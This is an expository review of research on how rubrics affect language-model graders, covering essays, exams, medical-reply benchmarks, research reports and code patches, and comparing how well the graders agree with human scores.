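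Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement. On the writing task with the most complex overall rubric, GPT-4o's scores correlated better with human scores on four of the five separate qualities (0.439 to 0.464) than on the overall score (0.437). On the two tasks with simpler rubrics, the correlation was lower for most separate qualities than for the overall score, by up to 0.12.

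This is weak evidence about complexity, because the researchers compared different tasks and different sets of human scores instead of making one rubric more complex. Llama's results also contradict it. On the task with the complex rubric, Llama's correlation was 0.576 for the overall score and lower for all five separate qualities.

### Twenty-two criteria in one prompt

Rubric detail caused a more practical problem in grading a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, converted the handwritten work of 252 students into text and had GPT-4 grade it. They compared three grading methods on the first of four problems, which was worth 15 points.

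| Scores requested | Material supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 criteria | Rubric | Many failed attempts |
| Five parts | Sample solution | Fewer failed attempts |
| One total | Sample solution | Very few failures, but frequent mistakes in adding up points |

An attempt failed if GPT-4 left out a score or awarded more points than were available, and the program then reran it. Kortemeyer and colleagues conclude that scoring by parts was more reliable, although it tended to miss nuances. The failures concern bookkeeping more than judgement, so they don't show that GPT-4 understood the physics less well with a detailed rubric. The methods also differed in whether they gave GPT-4 a rubric or a solution, so the effect of detail is hard to isolate.

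The 22 scores did show a problem with GPT-4's judgement. One criterion gave half a point for reading an entropy value from a table, and another gave a point for setting up the energy or entropy balance correctly. Teaching assistants often gave credit for only one of these, but GPT-4's scores for such criteria tended to rise and fall together. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 formed an overall impression and had limited ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

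Errors on individual criteria can cancel out in the total. On the first part of one student's answer, GPT-4 gave an average of 0.25 points over ten runs for a table value that the assistants had given the full 0.5, and 0.39 for a final result that they had given zero. With the other two criteria included, its total for the part was 2.01, compared with the assistants' 2.0. A student who relied on the feedback would still have been misled about which results were correct.

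Giving the model fewer criteria per call may avoid much of the trouble. The bioinformatics graders had at most four criteria at a time and almost never added up points wrongly. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024), a later study of thermodynamics exams, kept the detailed rubric in the prompt but told GPT-4 Turbo to grade only one part of the problem.

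### Fixing the standard and the scale

A rubric can't help with essays in quite the way that a reference answer helps with a finance question, because there is no single result for the grader to find. It can instead tell the grader which conventions the human markers follow. A simple model of a mark separates two kinds of convention:

mark = a + b(w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ)

Each q is the essay's quality in one respect, such as argument or grammar, and each w is the weight of that quality. The number a controls how generous the marks are, and b controls how widely they spread.

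Suppose one essay deserves 5 for argument and 2 for grammar, and another deserves 3 and 5. A marker who weights the two equally gives the essays 3.5 and 4.0, while one who puts 80% of the weight on argument gives them 4.4 and 3.4. The markers rank the essays differently even though neither has misread them. A grader with no rubric has to guess the weights and the scale, and a rubric or a set of graded examples can bring those guesses closer to what the markers use.

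If rubrics help in this way, they should help more when the grader's default scoring is further from the convention, and a short statement of the convention should often be enough. Yoshida's results with three models fit both predictions. By the same reasoning, a rubric will make grading worse if it makes the model stricter or more lenient than the human raters who used it, as happened with Gemini on TOEFL11 and Llama on ELLIPSE.

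There is stronger evidence that rubrics change the scale of the marks than that they change the weights. Rubrics lowered GPT-4's marks on all 12 astronomy questions, and rubrics and examples shifted the bioinformatics marks in opposite directions without much change in accuracy. Changes in a and b alone would produce this pattern without changing the ranking. Huynh and colleagues measured ranking directly and found that most changes to the essay rubrics had small effects on it.

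An official rubric may also leave out some of the markers' conventions, since people learn to apply it by discussing sample essays. Harada and colleagues imitated this training. A model scored ten essays at a time, compared its reasons and scores with the human scores, and rewrote the rubric. It kept the new version only if agreement rose on a separate set of essays. After ten rounds, a rubric that began as one line had raised QWK on ASAP from 0.17 to 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the official rubric. The revised rubrics contained explicit rules that tied particular features to particular scores.

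On TOEFL11, revision raised the one-line rubric's result from 0.57 to 0.64 but lowered the official rubric's from 0.58 to 0.56. The method needs 200 human-scored essays, and it improved results for only two of the five models on TOEFL11, compared with four on ASAP. The shared-standard problem applies here too, because the method revises the rubric to match the human markers' scores, whatever they are.

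### Keywords in place of criteria

The fixed-standard explanation assumes that a grader applies the criteria it receives. Some older results suggest that a grader may instead rely on words that usually appear in good answers. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) tested Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, on 12 middle-school science questions. Each question had 100 answers, divided evenly between two or three levels of achievement.

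| Rubric in the prompt | Answers placed in the right level |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Written by people | 50.4% |
| Written by Mixtral, with rubrics for other questions as models | 49.4% |
| The same, plus an overall description of each level | 54.6% |
| The same as the third row, plus graded answers | 48.4% |

Guessing would put between a third and a half of the answers in the correct level, depending on the question, so Mixtral without a rubric was hardly better than chance. Any rubric helped, but even with the best one, Mixtral put almost half of the answers in the wrong level.

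The evidence of shortcuts comes from the rubrics Mixtral wrote. One question asked pupils to explain how heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. When given graded answers, Mixtral wrote the criterion "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." The criterion omits what the pupil has to explain, that the added energy makes the molecules move faster. Across the 12 questions, Mixtral's rubrics matched the human ones less closely when it was given graded answers (an F1 of 0.35) than when it was not (0.66).

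Yet accuracy fell by only one percentage point, which could be due to chance with 1,200 answers. Pupils who mention the right terms usually understand the process, so a keyword criterion often gives the same score as a proper one. It becomes risky if pupils learn that the words are enough. However, Wu and colleagues inferred the shortcut from what Mixtral wrote, not from how it scored. A better test would add the keywords to wrong answers, or remove them from right ones, and see whether the scores changed.

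The thermodynamics scores suggest that GPT-4, a stronger model, had a related problem and graded many separate criteria on an overall impression. A grader can therefore match human totals without checking each criterion, and a more detailed rubric would not necessarily fix this.

### Finding the evidence before scoring

One remedy is to make the grader record its findings before it gives a score. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two calls to a language model. The first call searches the student's answer for the items in the rubric and fills in a fixed form. The second receives the form, the answer and the rubric, and returns the score.

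In one example, pupils had to say which of several plastics stretched most and suggest improvements to the experiment. A valid conclusion earns three points with two improvements and two points with one. A pupil concluded that plastic B stretched most and suggested stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The form recorded a valid conclusion but only one improvement, the weight, so the pupil got two points. If stating the type of plastic also counts as an improvement, the answer deserves three. Someone still has to judge whether it counts, but a teacher can see from the form why the pupil lost the point.

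The table shows QWK when the model scored in a single call and when it used the two steps. The number of items in the form is in brackets.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (3) | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
| Biology (1) | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| English (4) | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
| Essays (5) | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

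Agreement rose in nine of the 12 cases, including every case in English and essays, which had the most complex rubrics. For GPT-4o on essays, exact matches with the human score fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, although the paper's text reports a rise. In biology, where the rubric mainly requires counting key facts, both Llama models did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a task gains little from the extra step, while any mistake in the form carries over into the score.

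Mistakes in the form were fairly common. The researchers compared part of the output with annotations by two people. The count of key facts was exactly right for 86% of biology answers. For science answers, the count of improvements to the experiment's design was right in 72% of cases, and the count of improvements to its validity was right in 90%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of finding evidence from the effect of extra reasoning, because the comparison prompt asked for a score directly. Step-by-step reasoning alone greatly improved DeepSeek's blind marking of physics answers, and none of the models in this experiment was a reasoning model. A fairer comparison would let the single-call grader reason at length before scoring.

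Extraction also depends on how the form is worded. If it has a box for "mentions kinetic energy", a pupil can still earn credit just by using the phrase. A box for "explains that heating makes the molecules move faster" requires the pupil to connect the two, but someone has to write that box. Wang and colleagues prepared their forms by hand.

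## Question-specific rubrics for answers and code written by AI

A school can use one essay rubric for thousands of students who answer the same question, but AI developers test their models on thousands of different questions. Criteria that suit a question about chest pain are useless for judging a repair to a program, so many benchmarks include a separate rubric for each question. These rubrics are slow to write. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* that a benchmark of 101 tasks took more than 2,800 hours of human work. Developers would save most of that time if a model could write the rubrics, so it matters how much the human work improves them.

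### RAND's test of five grader designs

RAND, an American research organisation, compared five ways of using a rubric in automated grading. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, ran them on four collections that people had already scored:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by American school students.
- HarmBench: 596 responses by AI models to harmful requests, scored by how far the model complied.
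- BioTAQ: 48 answers by a small AI model to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria.
- TwistDNA: 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software.

The simplest design, "single rubric", puts the task, the answer and a description of each score into one prompt and asks for a score. The other four designs add steps. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The list-of-items design judges each criterion in a separate call and adds up the results. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The last design uses the program DSPy to search for the prompt wording that works best on a set of practice answers written by a model.

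The table shows GPT-4.1's normalised MAE, which is the average error as a fraction of the scale. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Design | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
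| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

RAND's main finding is that the single rubric lowered normalised MAE by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. The reduction was smallest on TwistDNA, where the baseline's error was 0.129, and largest on HarmBench, where it was 0.346. But the baseline graders used the same rubric with weaker models. These were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus, an older Llama model further trained for grading, on HarmBench. The 9 to 25 points therefore measure the advantage of a stronger model. They don't show what a rubric adds, because every grader had one.

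Comparing the designs on the same model is more informative, and in those comparisons the single rubric was usually best or close to it. But some of the large losses probably come from individual bad prompts. With the rewritten HarmBench rubric, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. With the DSPy prompt for TwistDNA, four of the five had an error of 0.188. Models of different ability are unlikely to have nearly the same error unless the prompt leads them to give nearly the same scores. These results show that automatic rewriting can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

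Judging criteria one at a time seemed to help weaker models. On BioTAQ, it cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155 and that of GPT-4o mini from 0.175 to 0.148, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

The researchers also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each, and three research assistants with little training in biology marked all the BioTAQ answers. Their average errors were 0.159 on the essays and 0.187 on biology, both higher than GPT-4.1's. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1 led by 3 percentage points on essays (significant) and 1.5 points on biology (not significant). The adjusted biology figure appears to compare GPT-4.1 with only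 one of the three people, because it uses a human error of 0.137. Without the adjustment, the biology lead was 5.3 points and significant. RAND estimates that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. Three people per test are too few to show how non-experts in general would compare.

### Agreement on physicians' criteria

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, contains medical conversations and criteria that physicians wrote for judging the AI system's replies. To check the automated grader, OpenAI had physicians judge some of the same replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the 60,896 resulting judgements. These judgements cover 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply asks for missing information, so they don't directly test the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

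GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, about as high as the physicians' agreement with one another. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians chose "met" in 77% of their judgements, but a grader that always chose "met" would have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

Newer graders have not clearly exceeded this level. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports an F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders on 52 of the original conversations, compared with 0.728 between physicians. The task itself may partly limit agreement, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

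Better wording would probably resolve only a little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. If a patient hasn't mentioned their age or other medicines, two physicians can apply the same clear criterion and still reach different verdicts.

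The criterion did affect how often replies passed, explaining 16% of the variation in the verdicts themselves. This helps to interpret a result from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, for which Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict graders' verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The program did better than chance. This could mean that wording biases graders, but the program could also have learned which criteria are easier to meet.

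### Yes-or-no and three-level verdicts

ResearchRubrics tests AI agents that search the web and write long reports. People with strong technical backgrounds, who were not specialists in every topic, wrote all 2,593 criteria. Each task has 20 to 43 criteria weighted from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults such as false statements. Nine people judged 303 reports by three commercial systems, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same reports.

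When the graders could judge the reports "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied" on a criterion, macro F1 was only 0.53 to 0.57. It was 0.72 to 0.76 when Sharma and colleagues reduced the same verdicts to yes or no by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

An invented example shows how this raises the score. Suppose humans and a grader judge 100 criteria as follows.

| Human verdict | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partial | Grader: not satisfied |
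|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Partial (20) | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not satisfied (30) | 4 | 7 | 19 |

The F1 is 0.74 for "satisfied", 0.24 for "partial" and 0.64 for "not satisfied", which gives a macro F1 of 0.54. Counting "partial" as "not satisfied" removes the 13 disagreements between those two levels. Both remaining verdicts then have an F1 of 0.74, so the macro F1 rises to 0.74 even though the grader's judgements have not changed.

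Part of the rise also comes from a higher chance level. A grader that assigned verdicts at random in these proportions would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. Agreement is still better with two levels after accounting for this, because people and graders have trouble agreeing on what counts as partial.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. Their results support the claim about ambiguity, but they do not show that yes-or-no verdicts rank reports at least as well, which the other claim requires. Merging the levels discards information that could matter, because a report that half meets every criterion gets the same score as one that meets none.

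### Human-written and model-written rubrics

HealthBench, ResearchRubrics and RAND's study all measure how well graders agree with people who apply the same criteria. None of them compares this with grading the same answers without a rubric, so they don't measure how much a rubric helps.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with and without rubrics. It used 1,147 pairs of AI responses from datasets that already recorded which response people preferred. Annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no checks for each task without seeing the responses. Some checks covered needs the user had not stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Graders chose the preferred response about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones.

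Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often the model chose the response that people preferred, where guessing would give 50%.

| Rubric | Chat | Code | Safety | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 55.2% |
| Written by the grader | 54.7% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
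| Learned from human preferences | 81.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 80.6% | 86.4% | 92.5% | 83.1% |

The human rubrics raised accuracy by 28 points, while the grader's own raised it by only 4. The larger gain therefore requires the right criteria, not just a list to work through. Using a stronger grader did not solve the problem, since GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own.

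Sun and colleagues argue that models write criteria that describe good answers in general, such as clarity and completeness. These criteria can't separate two responses that are both clear and complete. People more often name the specific error or omission in a weak answer.

Sun and colleagues got criteria of this kind from a model by showing it a preferred and a rejected response and asking what distinguished them. They built a bank of criteria from about 36,000 human preferences, concentrating on pairs that the existing criteria failed to separate. For a new task, a small program picks six criteria from the bank before the grader sees any response. The method nearly matched the human rubrics except on safety. It avoids writing each rubric by hand but still depends on a great deal of human judgement.

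The 28-point gain is probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary tasks, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs likely to mislead a grader, for example ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% on these pairs, which is worse than chance. However, the shared-standard problem is smaller here than in most of the other experiments, since the preferences came from existing datasets and the annotators wrote the rubrics without seeing the responses.

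*RAVEL* (2026) found a smaller gain from rubrics when it tested graders on AI-written texts for 200 writing tasks. Removing the rubric from the prompt lowered agreement with human preferences from 88–92% to 72–78%, depending on the type of task.

Models can also make good human criteria worse by expanding them. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand each ResearchRubrics criterion with qualifications and examples, macro F1 for yes-or-no verdicts fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above chance. Short examples written into the criteria had raised it by 1 to 3 points. The researchers suggest that the expansions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. For example, a requirement for "a cited study" could become a requirement for a recent, peer-reviewed study with its sample size, and a report that met the original might then fail.

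### Rubrics drafted from one known fix

In software, a developer often has one correct solution to each problem and can ask a model to turn it into a rubric. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google. They graded 115 patches (code changes) that an AI system had written to fix 48 bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed the bug, but a patch can pass and still be a poor repair, for instance because it hides the error instead of removing its cause.

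Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the known fix. One engineer then edited the draft and another checked the edits. Three people used the revised rubrics to label each patch valid or invalid, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 44 valid and 71 invalid. Gemini then graded the patches. In the table, recall is the share of valid patches it accepted, and precision is the share of accepted patches that were valid. The two columns of counts were calculated from these figures.

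| Additional material | Accepts, of 44 valid | Accepts, of 71 invalid | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fix | 37 | 29 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Draft rubric | 29 | 19 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Revised rubric | 41 | 22 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Gemini rejected 15 valid patches with the draft rubric. With the revised one, it rejected only 3 but accepted three more bad patches. Precision still rose, because the number of valid patches it accepted grew faster. The human revision therefore corrected most of the under-crediting and left over-crediting about the same.

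Shi and colleagues attribute the rise in recall mainly to edits that removed criteria copied too closely from the known fix. Their sample rubric shows how such a criterion could arise. The bug was a variable with no starting value, and the rubric requires the programmer to set the value in the line that declares the variable. A patch that sets the same value in every constructor (the code that runs when the program creates an object) could also fix the bug, but it would fail the criterion. The graders of mathematical proofs had the same problem when a marking scheme followed one solution.

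However, engineers removed this kind of overfitting from only 10 of the 50 drafts. In 31 drafts, they removed other unnecessary demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal or that the patch must add tests. These demands would also cause a grader to reject valid patches, and the researchers did not test the two kinds of edit separately. Engineers deleted text from 39 drafts and added text to 3. The median edit changed 14% of the draft's length, so revising a draft is probably much quicker than writing a rubric from scratch.

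Some of the improvement must come from the shared standard, because the people who labelled the patches used the revised rubrics too. An earlier test in the same study suggests how much a rubric can change a verdict. Three engineers each wrote rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 patches. When they judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubrics, their kappa with their own earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Gemini's kappa with the draft rubrics was 0.38, which is in the same range, so a person using the drafts might have disagreed with the final labels about as often as Gemini did.

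The engineers' test also shows why a team would want a common rubric, whoever does the grading. Kappa between pairs of engineers was 0.19 to 0.39 when each used their own rubrics and 0.53 to 0.84 when both used the same rubric.

### Rubrics based on similar questions

A benchmark's owner may have human-written rubrics for some questions and need more for others. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested whether a model can use the existing rubrics to write the missing ones. For each new HealthBench question, a search program finds the 20 most similar questions that already have rubrics. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, then writes a rubric for the new question with those 20 questions and their rubrics in its prompt.

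To test the generated rubrics, a second Qwen model graded replies to 300 questions twice, once with the physicians' rubric and once with the generated one. The table shows the average score and Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Source of the rubric | Correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| No examples | 0.43 | −0.04 |
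| Model trained on human rubrics | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 20 random examples | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 20 similar examples, with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 20 similar examples, no reasoning | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians | 1 | 0.37 |

Similar examples helped most, but the best correlation was only 0.55, so the two rubrics often put replies in a different order. The figures also don't directly measure agreement with people, since they compare one grader's scores under two rubrics. And the method needs a large stock of human-written rubrics for related questions.

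Criteria that take points off for good behaviour probably explain the negative average for rubrics written without examples, though Dhole and Agichtein do not discuss this. In a published example, a woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. One generated criterion, which carries −5 points, is that the reply avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care. A grader that reads this literally will take five points off a reply that rightly avoids such advice. Five of the ten criteria have the same fault, so a reply that did everything right would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero.

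Graders can make a similar mistake even when the rubric is sound. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested it on an invented reply that consisted only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the reply broke the rule, but then returned the verdict "met".

With similar examples in the prompt, the model made fewer such errors in the rural case and included more practical detail, such as how to prepare for the journey to a hospital. Across all questions, it missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%. It also repeated itself more. For example, it might reward a reply for advising a transfer and penalise it for failing to, which counts the same point twice.

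Dhole and Agichtein also compared rubrics with different levels of detail. Several Qwen graders chose between a physician's reply and a bad one, and they did best with criteria written for the question. Very general criteria led to many ties because both replies met them. But a model had written the bad replies by following rubrics for unrelated questions, so question-specific criteria were almost certain to identify them.

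### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

If several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim used this idea to repair rubrics without human scores, and tested it on news summaries, HealthBench replies and lines of dialogue. Five graders judged a small set of items on 75 criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria they had disagreed about most, using the disputed items and the graders' reasons. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria. The graders then scored a larger set of items with each version of the criteria.

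Agreement among the five graders is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two graders. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so only its direction is comparable across datasets.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
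| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the result for summaries was significant after correction for multiple tests. Alpha rose there from 0.577 to 0.646, and the control edits produced almost none of this rise. So disagreement was a sign that the graders were reading a criterion differently. But their agreement with the experts did not change detectably.

Agreement with people, the second measure, was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, although each difference could be due to chance. The test on HealthBench was weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

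A model that rewrites an ambiguous criterion has no information about which reading the experts used. Suppose the experts took "the summary should be concise" to mean that it should not repeat itself. Two of five graders interpret it the same way, but the other three interpret it to mean that the summary should be short. If the new version asks for a short summary, all five graders will agree with each other, but the two that had matched the experts will no longer match them.

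A majority of graders can be wrong for other reasons too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, on seven sets of items with rating scales. On every set, the four graders agreed more with one another than with the human scores. For English learners' essays, the average QWK was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and human scores. For AI replies to user requests, the averages were 0.66 and 0.31.

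The graders also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the language models had scored the items that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The models had given the same wrong score in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many of these wrong scores.

Shared training data could explain this, but so could the rubrics. The graders used the researchers' versions of the criteria, while the human raters had followed the original instructions. On six of the seven sets, every grader scored lower on average than the people did, which would be expected if the rubrics left out a convention about how generous to be. Adding more graders would not fix such an omission. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between graders to find unclear criteria, then using a small number of human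 scores or the raters' instructions to decide what each criterion should mean.
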